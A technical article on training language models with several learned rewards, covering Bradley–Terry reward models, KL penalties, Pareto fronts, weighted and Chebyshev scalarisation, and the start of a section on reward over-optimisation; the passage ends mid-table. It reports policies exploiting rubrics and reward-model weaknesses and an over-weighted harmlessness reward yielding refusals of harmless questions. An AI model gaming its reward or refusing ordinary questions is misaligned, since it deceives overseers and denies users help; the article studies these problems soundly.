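# Over-optimisation of learned reward models in multi-objective AI training

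## Training a model on several learned rewards

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In the next phase, the model writes answers to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. No formula computes how helpful an answer is, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, on human judgements and use its output as the reward. Over-optimisation is the stage of this training when the reward model's score keeps rising but the quality people wanted falls.

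Developers often use several rewards together, for instance one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity. Multi-objective optimisation, the mathematics of conflicting aims, has theorems about which trade-offs are worth having and which of those a weighted sum of the rewards can find. These theorems assume that the exact value of every objective is known, but a reward model gives only an estimate.

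### From human comparisons to a reward model

In reinforcement learning, the language model is called a policy, written $\pi$. It assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Sampling means drawing a response according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Annotators read a prompt with two sampled responses and mark the one they prefer.

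The usual bridge from these marks to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison. It assumes that every response has a reward $r$ and that the probability of preferring $a$ to $b$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, that is, they look for the parameters $\phi$ under which the recorded preferences are most probable. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other, Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, writes the quantity to minimise as

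$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big].$$

If 75 of 100 annotators prefer $a$ to $b$, the reward difference that best fits that pair alone is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, because $\sigma(\ln 3) = 0.75$. In practice most pairs have few labels, and the reward model has to generalise from them to responses that nobody compared.

The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes nothing, and the zero point is arbitrary. The size of the differences reflects how consistently annotators agreed, which makes weights harder to interpret when several rewards are combined. If people prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, no assignment of rewards can reproduce their preferences.

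### The training objective and its penalty

With a reward model in hand, developers look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses sampled from the trained policy. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as the trained policy concentrates on responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

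The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only near the text it learned from. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation moves a policy into regions where the evaluator had little training data and superficial correlates of quality dominate the score. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty discourages this. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the starting policy gives each a probability of one half, and the reward model scores one higher by 1. The best policy weights each response by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ it picks the favoured response 73% of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.11 from the starting policy. At $\beta = 0.1$ it picks that response more than 99.99% of the time, with a divergence of 0.69. Choosing $\beta$ therefore amounts to choosing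 a KL budget, which limits how far the policy may move from its start, whether the changes are useful or harmful.

Some developers train without a KL penalty. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five such runs. They clip each sample's weight in an update, which restrains individual steps but does not bound the model's total drift.

The updates often use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy samples several responses to one prompt and the algorithm compares each response's reward with the group's average. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with four responses, whose rewards are 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives 0.91, −1.51, −0.30 and 0.91. The update makes the two correct responses more probable, the partly correct one slightly less probable and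 the wrong one much less probable.

### Why one reward is seldom enough

Developers want models to meet goals that conflict. Paunova gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that should be helpful, harmless, honest, concise and true to the company's tone. A thorough explanation is less concise, and a very cautious chatbot refuses legitimate queries. If annotators give only one overall verdict, each of them decides individually how to weigh these goals, and the developer cannot change the weighting afterwards.

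Much of the data also comes with separate ratings. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, cite UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness as well as an overall score. If only the winning response is recorded, a pair rated 1 and 5 counts the same as a pair rated 2 and 3. Their reward model, ArmoRM, predicted 19 ratings drawn from eight datasets, and a small network weighted them according to the prompt, giving safety more weight when a prompt invited unsafe answers. The resulting rewards were still not cleanly separate, because most of the objectives correlated strongly with verbosity. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each objective's score until the correlation vanished on a reference dataset.

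Other rewards need no human comparisons. A verifier is a check of correctness, such as a set of unit tests for code. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria, which another language model usually marks. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, being able to verify an answer does not settle what to reward or by how much, since a developer may also care about style, consistency and length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the common solution for reasoning models as a formula:

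$$R = w_{\text{ans}} R_{\text{answer}} + w_{\text{proc}} R_{\text{process}} + w_{\text{fmt}} R_{\text{format}} - w_{\text{unsafe}} C_{\text{safety}} - w_{\text{len}} C_{\text{length}}.$$

Linear scalarisation replaces several objectives with their weighted sum. For example, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) puts the scores from a five-part rubric and a rule-based verifier on the same range, then weights them nine to one. It keeps the verifier to guard against exploitation of the rubric. Rubrics can be exploited because, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses, training teaches the policy to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, whatever the rubric was meant to capture.

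### A recipe that combines them

NVIDIA published an unusually complete training recipe in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). One stage trains the policy on many verifiable tasks at once: competition mathematics, code with unit tests, multiple-choice science, answers in a required data format, and tool use in a simulated workplace. Each batch contains a fixed ratio of samples from each domain, which works much like assigning weights to the domains. NVIDIA trained on all the tasks together because training on a single environment often caused lasting drops in performance on other benchmarks.

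A separate stage uses human preferences. Its generative reward model writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking from 1 to 6. NVIDIA trained this reward model by reinforcement learning on human preference data and a synthetic safety set, with a reward that fell the further the model's scores were from the recorded ones. NVIDIA used this method instead of the Bradley–Terry likelihood, arguing that generative reward models generalise better.

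The policy then samples 16 responses per prompt. Comparing all pairs would take 120 comparisons, so the procedure arranges the responses in a circle and compares each with its neighbour, in both orders to cancel any preference for position. A response's base reward is the average of its scores from two matches. Training on the base reward alone made responses much longer, mostly in the reasoning that precedes the answer and that the reward model never sees. NVIDIA therefore added terms for brevity:

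$$R_i = R_i^{\text{base}} + 0.5\, \tilde{w}_i^{\text{think}} + 0.5\, \tilde{w}_i^{\text{answer}}.$$

Each $\tilde{w}$ compares a response's length with the others in its group, and its values for the shortest and longest differ by 1. So a response with both the shortest reasoning and the shortest answer gains one point over a response with the longest of each, where helpfulness is scored from 1 to 5. The response with the shortest reasoning gets a further bonus of 0.5, and so does the one with the shortest answer, if its base reward is in the top fifth of the group. NVIDIA reports 30% less verbosity with no loss of accuracy.

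Modified forms of the recipe are still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) keeps the length terms and the bonus. NVIDIA built a larger reward model for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) after observing that more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the old one. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) also uses the larger model. This reward model can score a response on several stated principles, but only its overall scores are used to train the policy. Part of the trade-off between aims is therefore learned by the reward model rather than set by developers.

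### Dominance, fronts and weights

The terms used to compare trade-offs between objectives predate language models. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) represents a policy's value as a vector, with one expected reward per objective. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available policy dominates it, and the Pareto-optimal policies form the Pareto front.

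The table shows four made-up responses to a user who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Each response represents a policy that always gives it. The last three columns show weighted sums, with the weight on helpfulness listed first.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weights 0.8, 0.2 | Weights 0.5, 0.5 | Weights 0.2, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full chemistry, with quantities | 9 | 3 | **7.8** | 6.0 | 4.2 |
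| B: list of combinations, with warnings | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | **7.0** | 7.0 |
| C: "read the label" | 4 | 6 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| D: refusal | 1 | 9 | 2.6 | 5.0 | **7.4** |

B dominates C because it is both more helpful and less harmful. None of the four dominates A, B or D, so these three form the front. Dominance does not determine which of the three is best, because moving from B to A gains 2 points of helpfulness but loses 4 of harmlessness, and whether that is an improvement depends on what people want.

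A weight vector sets how much one point on each objective counts. Its entries are positive and sum to 1. In the table, A has the highest weighted score when the weight on helpfulness exceeds two thirds, D when it is below one quarter, and B in between. No weights give C the highest score. A policy may also randomise. One that gives A and D half the time each has an expected value of 5 for helpfulness and 6 for harmlessness, and B dominates it.

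### What a score leaves out

The table simply stipulates its values. In training, nobody has them. The true reward on an objective is the quantity that people actually want increased, and no instrument reads it off. The proxy reward is the score that training uses in its place, whether from a reward model, a rubric or a verifier. For a single objective the relation is

$$\text{measured score} = \text{true reward} + \text{model error} + \text{scoring noise}.$$

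Model error is the systematic gap between proxy and true reward for a given response. In an example from *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness reward model used in training gave such refusals a high score, while a second reward model, kept out of training, penalised them. The second model is also a proxy, but refusing this question clearly does not improve safety. Scoring the refusal again with the training reward model would repeat the error.

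Scoring noise is random variation in the measured score. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports it in cybersecurity tasks where a policy has to construct an input that triggers a particular bug. A language model judge gave different verdicts on the same input from run to run, so the developers replaced it with a fixed rule that compares the type and location of the crash. Where no such rule exists, averaging repeated scorings reduces the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 points and is independent between scorings, the mean of 16 scorings has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Averaging does not change the model error.

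Measurements rarely separate the two cleanly. In a test on videos of robots, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) cut the average distance between automatic scores and human ratings from 1.11 to 0.72 by using continuous scores and eight repeated evaluations. The result doesn't separate the effects of these two changes, and the remaining 0.72 may combine leftover noise, inconsistency among the human raters and model error. Repeated judgements can also agree and be wrong. The MiMo developers used such agreement to find ambiguous items in rubrics for office tasks, then had a reviewing model examine whole attempts for criteria that rejected valid work or accepted incomplete work.

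Noise can also become systematic error, because a reward model fitted to an annotator's random mistake repeats its effect every time it scores an output. Developers sometimes face a trade-off between noise and systematic error. *GLM-5* (2026) describes generative reward models as harder to exploit but more variable in their scores, and combines them with other reward models and fixed rules.

With several objectives, each proxy has its own error and noise. A developer can search for the proxy front, the set of trade-offs that are Pareto-optimal as measured by the proxies, but people care about the true front, the set that is Pareto-optimal in the true rewards. Which guarantees about fronts and weights still hold when a developer can optimise only the proxies?

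## What a weighted sum can reach when the rewards are exact

Two theorems connect weighted sums with the Pareto front. Maximising a sum with positive weights always gives a Pareto-optimal policy. Conversely, if the set of achievable rewards is convex, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises the sum for some choice of weights. Both theorems assume that the scores equal the true rewards, and so does this section.

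Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ on objective $i$, and let $J(\pi)$ be the vector of these rewards. The achievable set contains $J(\pi)$ for every policy available to the developer. Linear scalarisation means searching for the policy with the largest weighted sum $\sum_i w_i J_i(\pi)$.

### From weights to the front, and back

Suppose every weight is positive and $\pi$ maximises the weighted sum. If some available policy $\pi'$ dominated $\pi$, then $J_i(\pi') \ge J_i(\pi)$ would hold for every objective, strictly for at least one. Multiplying by the weights and adding up would give

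$$\sum_i w_i J_i(\pi') > \sum_i w_i J_i(\pi),$$

which contradicts the choice of $\pi$. So no available policy dominates $\pi$.

The proof assumes nothing about what kind of policies are available, so it applies to three canned replies as well as to a large neural network. It does require $\pi$ to be the maximiser, so it gives no guarantee for a training run that stops short of the maximum.

The weights also have to be positive. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two options worth (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). If all the weight is on the first objective, the options tie, although the second option dominates the first. When some weights are zero, a policy that maximises the weighted sum is only guaranteed to be weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy beats it on every objective.

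The converse requires the achievable set to be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points lies inside it. Every Pareto-optimal policy then maximises the weighted sum for some non-negative weights. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves this by separating two convex sets. With two objectives, the points that beat a Pareto-optimal point on both form a quadrant above and to the right of it, which contains no achievable points. A straight line can separate any two convex sets that do not overlap, so one passes through the Pareto-optimal point with the quadrant on one side and the achievable set on the other. The direction perpendicular to this line gives the weights. Neither weight can be negative, because the quadrant extends without limit in both directions and a negative weight would put some of its points on the wrong side of the line.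 With these weights, no achievable point has a higher weighted sum than the Pareto-optimal point.

Some Pareto-optimal points can be reached only by giving one objective a weight of exactly zero. Suppose the achievable set is a quarter of a disc, with both rewards non-negative and $J_1^2 + J_2^2 \le 1$. The point (1, 0) is Pareto-optimal, since no other point has a first reward of 1, but any positive weight on the second objective moves the maximum of the weighted sum away from it. Grand-Clément shows that positive weights are enough to reach every Pareto-optimal point when the set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners.

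If the set of achievable rewards is convex, a weighted sum can reach every point on the Pareto front. Only the front has to bulge outward, though, and the rest of the set can have any shape. No choice of weights reaches points that lie in a dent in the front.

### Why random policies remove the dents

A developer who can use any stochastic policy never faces a dent. For a given prompt, the expected reward is $\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r_i(x, y)$, which is linear in the probabilities. Take two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ and a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The policy that gives each response the probability $\lambda \pi(y \mid x) + (1 - \lambda)\pi'(y \mid x)$ has the value

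$$\lambda J(\pi) + (1 - \lambda) J(\pi').$$

As $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1, this traces the straight line between the two policies' values, so the achievable set is convex.

The mixture is still a valid policy for a language model, which writes one token at a time rather than picking a whole response from a list. One way to run it is to toss a weighted coin before the first token and follow the chosen policy for the whole response. Grand-Clément's construction avoids the coin toss by averaging the two policies' next-step probabilities at each step, giving more weight to the policy that was more likely to have produced the sequence so far. A language model conditions on all the text so far, so in principle it can represent this rule.

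If there are finitely many prompts and possible responses, the achievable set is a polytope with deterministic policies at its corners. A deterministic policy always gives the same response to the same prompt. Qiu and colleagues prove the polytope result for sequential decisions, and conclude that maximising a weighted sum with positive weights yields all the Pareto-optimal stochastic policies and no others. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers the broader class of objectives that combine $K$ expected costs and improve whenever one cost falls while the others stay fixed. Every such objective has an optimum that is a mixture of at most $K$ Pareto-optimal deterministic policies.

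Linearity also makes weighted sums easy to optimise. The weighted sum of expected rewards equals the expected value of the weighted sum, so a developer can add up the weighted scores of each response and train with an ordinary single-reward algorithm. As Grand-Clément points out, this depends on the objectives sharing one environment. If the same action has different consequences under different objectives, maximising even an equally weighted sum of two objectives is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for the general case. This problem does not arise when all the rewards score the same response.

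### A balanced response that no weights select

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, each scored on helpfulness and harmlessness, in that order. A is a complete but dangerous answer that scores (1, 0), B is a refusal that scores (0, 1), and C is a partial, fairly safe answer that scores (0.4, 0.4). None of the three dominates another.

With weight $w$ on helpfulness, A scores $w$, B scores $1 - w$ and C scores 0.4. The larger of $w$ and $1 - w$ is always at least 0.5, so maximising the weighted sum never selects C.

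This doesn't contradict the converse theorem. A policy that gives A half the time and B half the time has an expected value of (0.5, 0.5), which dominates C. Once a developer allows random policies, C is no longer Pareto-optimal, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a weighted sum can reach it.

The mixture may be better only on average, since half of its users receive a dangerous answer and the other half a refusal. Of the three responses, only C gives every user some reward on both objectives. The theorem compares expected rewards, so a developer who cares about individual responses has to include that concern in the objective.

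### What the KL penalty changes

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty carries over to a weighted sum of rewards. Write $r_w(y) = \sum_i w_i r_i(y)$ for the weighted reward of a response to one prompt, and define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r_w(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r_w(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the training objective turns it into

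$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r_w(y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

Suppose the starting policy in the example gives each response a probability of one third, the weights are equal and $\beta = 0.1$. The weighted rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so the probabilities are proportional to $e^5$, $e^5$ and $e^4$. A and B get about 42.2% each and C gets about 15.5%. C gets any probability only because the penalty keeps the policy close to the starting policy. Its share falls to 6.3% at $\beta = 0.05$ and approaches zero as $\beta$ does. Changing the weights can't raise C's share, because equal weights already maximise it.

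The penalised optimum has an expected reward of 0.484 on each objective, so the even mixture of A and B dominates it. But the mixture has a KL divergence of 0.41 from the starting policy, compared with 0.08 for the penalised optimum. No policy with a divergence of 0.08 or less dominates the penalised optimum, because a policy that did would have a higher weighted reward and no larger penalty.

The converse theorem also holds within a fixed KL budget. A mixture of two policies never has a larger divergence than the more divergent of the two, so mixing policies that are within the budget keeps the result within it. The achievable set is therefore smaller but still convex.

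### Balance in each response or on average

A developer who wants C can reward the lower of the two scores. It then matters a great deal whether the minimum comes before or after the averaging:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(r_1, r_2)\big] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min\big(\mathbb{E}[r_1],\, \mathbb{E}[r_2]\big).$$

If we take the minimum for each response, it is 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.4 for C, so the best policy always gives C. If we take the minimum of the expected rewards, it is 0.5 for an even mixture of A and B and 0.4 for C, so the mixture is better. For any policy, the average of the per-response minimums can never exceed the minimum of the expected rewards, because each response that scores low on one objective lowers that average, even if other responses score high on the same objective.

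Hayes and colleagues make the same distinction for a daily commute. A traveller may want cost and comfort to balance out over many trips or within each trip, and the two goals require different methods.

A developer can compute the per-response minimum for each response and use it like any other reward. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the same starting policy, it raises C's share from 15.5% to 96.5%. The minimum over expectations is harder to use, because the averages can't be computed from a single response. Grand-Clément shows that it equals the lowest weighted sum over all possible weights, which puts all the weight on the objective where the policy's average is lowest. Maximising this minimum also gives a weaker guarantee than maximising a positively weighted sum. If no policy scores above 1 on the first objective, policies worth (1, 1) and (1, 2) tie, even though the second dominates the first.

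### Why papers disagree about fixed weights

Some papers on language models state without qualification that weighted sums miss part of the front. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that fixed weights "provably fail to capture non-convex Pareto fronts" and treat this as a serious limitation for language models. Qiu and colleagues prove that weighted sums can reach the whole front. Both claims can be true because they concern different sets of policies.

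If only deterministic policies are allowed, the available values in the example are A, B and C. C is then Pareto-optimal but lies in a dent in the front, so no choice of weights selects it. If all stochastic policies are allowed, the front is the straight line from A to B, and weights can reach all of it. Lu and colleagues support their claim by citing Hayes and colleagues and *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013). In that survey, the answer depends on both which policies the user allows and how the user combines the objectives.

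A real language model falls between these cases. It is stochastic, but its network can represent only some distributions over responses, and a mixture of two representable policies may not be among them. Suppose a network has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and $e$. Raising $\theta$ always increases expected helpfulness and lowers expected harmlessness, so every setting is Pareto-optimal within this family. At $\theta = 0$ the network gives C 58% of the time and has an expected value of (0.44, 0.44). No weights select that setting, because its weighted sum is always 0.44, while a large positive or negative $\theta$ gets close to 0.5 or more. So a limited network can have a dented front even though all its policies are random. A developer could fill the dent by training two networks and choosing between them at random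 for each request, but the balance would then again hold only on average.

Lu and colleagues give a different reason, arguing that random outputs from a parameterised policy make the mapping from parameters to objectives highly non-convex. That can make the maximum hard to find, but it doesn't show that the front has a dent. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) studies KL-penalised problems that are generally non-convex in the policy. The same problems become convex when described by how often the policy visits each situation and takes each action there, and weights then reach the entire front. This result assumes that the policy can take any form, so it also leaves open whether weights can reach the entire front when the policy is a limited network.

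The experiments by Lu and colleagues do not show how large the dents in the front are in practice. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, with rule-based rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They tested two methods. The first keeps the developer's weights but multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest version of the model has extended the front found so far. The second changes the weights during training. It computes a separate gradient for each objective, which is the direction in which the parameters should move to improve that objective, and gives more weight to objectives whose gradient is large and points the same way as the others.

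The table shows their results from GRPO training with the changing weights. Each row averages over the non-dominated versions of the model that training produced.

| Weights | Accuracy | Response length | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, favouring accuracy | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, equal | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, favouring brevity and clarity | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Changing | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |

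The changing weights did at least as well on every measure. With another training algorithm, RLOO, they produced shorter and clearer answers, but accuracy was 0.820, compared with 0.830 for one of the fixed settings.

These results are not evidence of a dent in the front, because no available policy can dominate one that truly maximises a positively weighted sum, whatever the front's shape. If changing the weights produces a policy that dominates the result of a fixed-weight run, the fixed-weight run most likely had not reached its maximum. Lu and colleagues' observations during training fit this explanation. The model learned conciseness quickly, after which the weight on conciseness settled at about 0.2 and most of the weight it had lost went to accuracy. Runs with changing weights also reached their front in about six fewer training steps on average, out of roughly 70. The experiments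 therefore support changing the weights as a faster way to train, but they leave open whether it can reach trade-offs that no fixed weights could.

Another family of methods combines the separate gradients until it reaches a Pareto-stationary point, where no small change to the parameters improves every objective.

### Chebyshev scalarisation, constraints and hypervolume

Chebyshev scalarisation can find points in a dent. It measures how far a policy falls short of the best achievable value on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and minimises the largest result:

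$$\min_\pi \; \max_i \; \lambda_i \big(J_i^* + \iota - J_i(\pi)\big).$$

Here $J_i^*$ is the best value any policy achieves on objective $i$ alone, and $\iota$ is a small positive constant. In the example, both best values are 1. With equal weights and ignoring $\iota$, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C, so C is the best deterministic policy by this measure.

Every Pareto-optimal policy minimises the largest weighted shortfall for some positive weights, and the proof does not require convexity. If each $\lambda_i$ is proportional to one over the policy's shortfall on objective $i$, all its weighted shortfalls are equal. Any policy with a lower maximum would then have to be better on every objective, which is impossible because the original policy is Pareto-optimal. Some solutions may be only weakly Pareto-optimal, but a solution with no ties is always Pareto-optimal.

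Chebyshev scalarisation works on expected rewards, so it does not protect individual responses. If stochastic policies are allowed, the even mixture of A and B has a largest weighted shortfall of 0.25, which is smaller than C's.

The Chebyshev version gives better control over a flat front. On the line from A to B, every policy has rewards that sum to 1. A linear sum with equal weights scores all these policies the same, and with any other weights it selects one end of the line. In the Chebyshev version, a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness selects the policy with rewards (0.7, 0.3). Qiu and colleagues recommend it for this reason. The optimisation problem is harder, however, because the maximum has kinks and the best value on each objective is not known in advance. Their algorithm alternates between updating the policy, a separate policy for each objective and a set of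 auxiliary weights. It works only for stochastic policies, and they leave the deterministic case open.

A developer can also choose a trade-off by setting a constraint, for example by maximising expected helpfulness while requiring expected harmlessness of at least 0.3. C is then the best of the three deterministic policies. If stochastic policies are allowed, the best one gives A 70% of the time and B 30%. If every response must score at least 0.3 for harmlessness, the policy has to avoid A altogether, and C is best again. Roijers and colleagues stress that a constraint takes priority over the other objectives, so any policy that violates it ranks below every policy that satisfies it. But with a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one objective can always offset a loss on another. A later section covers the problems with constrained training on learned rewards.

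Hypervolume measures a set of trade-offs as a whole. For two objectives, the developer picks a reference point that is no better than any of the results, draws a rectangle from it to each result, and measures the total area, counting overlaps once. Adding a point that no other point dominates usually increases the area. Lu and colleagues' first method uses this increase as its signal that the model has extended the front.

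The covered area depends on the reference point. With the reference at (0, 0), A and B cover no area, because each scores zero on one objective, and C covers 0.16. With the reference at (−1, −1), the three together cover 3.16, and removing A would reduce this by 0.60, almost a fifth. The area also depends on the units, since doubling the scale of one reward doubles every area.

### Even steps in weight, uneven steps along the front

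Developers who want a range of trade-offs often train one policy for each of several evenly spaced weights. These policies may cluster on the front even where weights can reach all of it. The table shows the KL-penalised optimum for responses A, B and C at $\beta = 0.1$, with the weight on helpfulness rising from 0.5 to 1. Weights below 0.5 give the mirror image.

| Weight on helpfulness | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Expected helpfulness | Expected harmlessness | KL divergence |
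|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.2% | 42.2% | 15.5% | 0.484 | 0.484 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 78.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 0.830 | 0.149 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 | 93.6% | 1.7% | 4.7% | 0.955 | 0.036 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 98.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.987 | 0.010 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 99.3% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.996 | 0.003 | 1.06 |
| 1.0 | 99.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.998 | 0.001 | 1.08 |

The first step of 0.1 in the weight raises expected helpfulness by 0.345 and the last by 0.003. Without the penalty, the policy would jump from one end of the front to the other as the weight passed 0.5. The penalty makes this change fast but continuous. The last column shows that, with $\beta$ fixed, the policies at the ends move much further from the starting policy than the one in the middle, so a sweep over weights also varies the KL budget.

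Jiang and colleagues give a formula for the speed. They count the KL penalty as part of each objective, and for a single prompt their result amounts to

$$v(w) = \frac{1}{\beta} \sqrt{w^2 + (1 - w)^2}\; \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_w}(r_1 - r_2),$$

where $\pi_w$ is the optimal policy at weight $w$. Moving weight from one objective to the other changes each response's score in proportion to $r_1 - r_2$. This shifts the probabilities only if the policy still samples responses that differ in $r_1 - r_2$. In the example the speed is about 6 at equal weights, where the policy is split between A and B, and about 0.03 at the end, where it almost always gives A.

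Their method, SURF, chooses weights that land at equal distances along the front. If the speed is known, adding it up over the weights gives the distance travelled, and the developer can find the weight for each desired position. Otherwise, SURF starts with evenly spaced weights, then repeatedly trains the policies for a while, measures the distances between neighbouring results and adjusts the weights. On Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem that trades the value of a treasure against the time taken to reach it, evenly spaced weights left the largest gap between results 17 times the size of the smallest. SURF reduced this ratio to 1.45 and roughly doubled the hypervolume. Merging already trained models gave a lower ratio of 1.04 on the same problem, but the merged policies were not on the front, so even spacing alone proves little.

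The gain was less certain for a language model. Jiang and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using one reward for quality and another for faithfulness to the post. With the same amount of training, SURF lowered the average ratio of largest to smallest gap from 5.9 to 2.9, but the standard deviation around 2.9 was 5.4 because each estimate used only 64 prompts. A steadier measure, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30. Both rewards came from learned reward models, so SURF spaced the policies more evenly along the proxy front, and their spacing in true rewards is unknown.

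## Over-optimisation of a single learned reward

Measuring how the true reward changes as a proxy reward rises is expensive, because each measurement needs many new human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a gold reward model, a large fixed reward model whose scores count as the true reward within the experiment. Most later experiments on over-optimisation use the same design.

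### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used the gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. On their scale, the starting policy averages zero and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold score.

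They optimised with best-of-$n$ sampling and with reinforcement learning. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's parameters. The resulting KL divergence from the starting policy is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. For reinforcement learning they used PPO, a standard algorithm that limits the size of each update. Their main PPO runs had no KL penalty.

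One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's, which shows that the gold model makes mistakes too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

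### The two curves and their peaks

Single prompts give erratic results, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. Let $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward is close to

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \quad \text{for best-of-}n, \qquad R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d) \quad \text{for reinforcement learning.}$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ are positive and differ between methods and reward models. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. They don't expect the reinforcement learning formula to hold near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

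The peak is where the slope is zero. The slope is $a - 2bd$ for best-of-$n$ and $a - b \ln d - b$ for reinforcement learning. Solving for $d$ and substituting back gives the first two rows of the table, and setting $R(d) = 0$ gives the third.

| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $a/(2b)$ | $e^{a/b - 1}$ |
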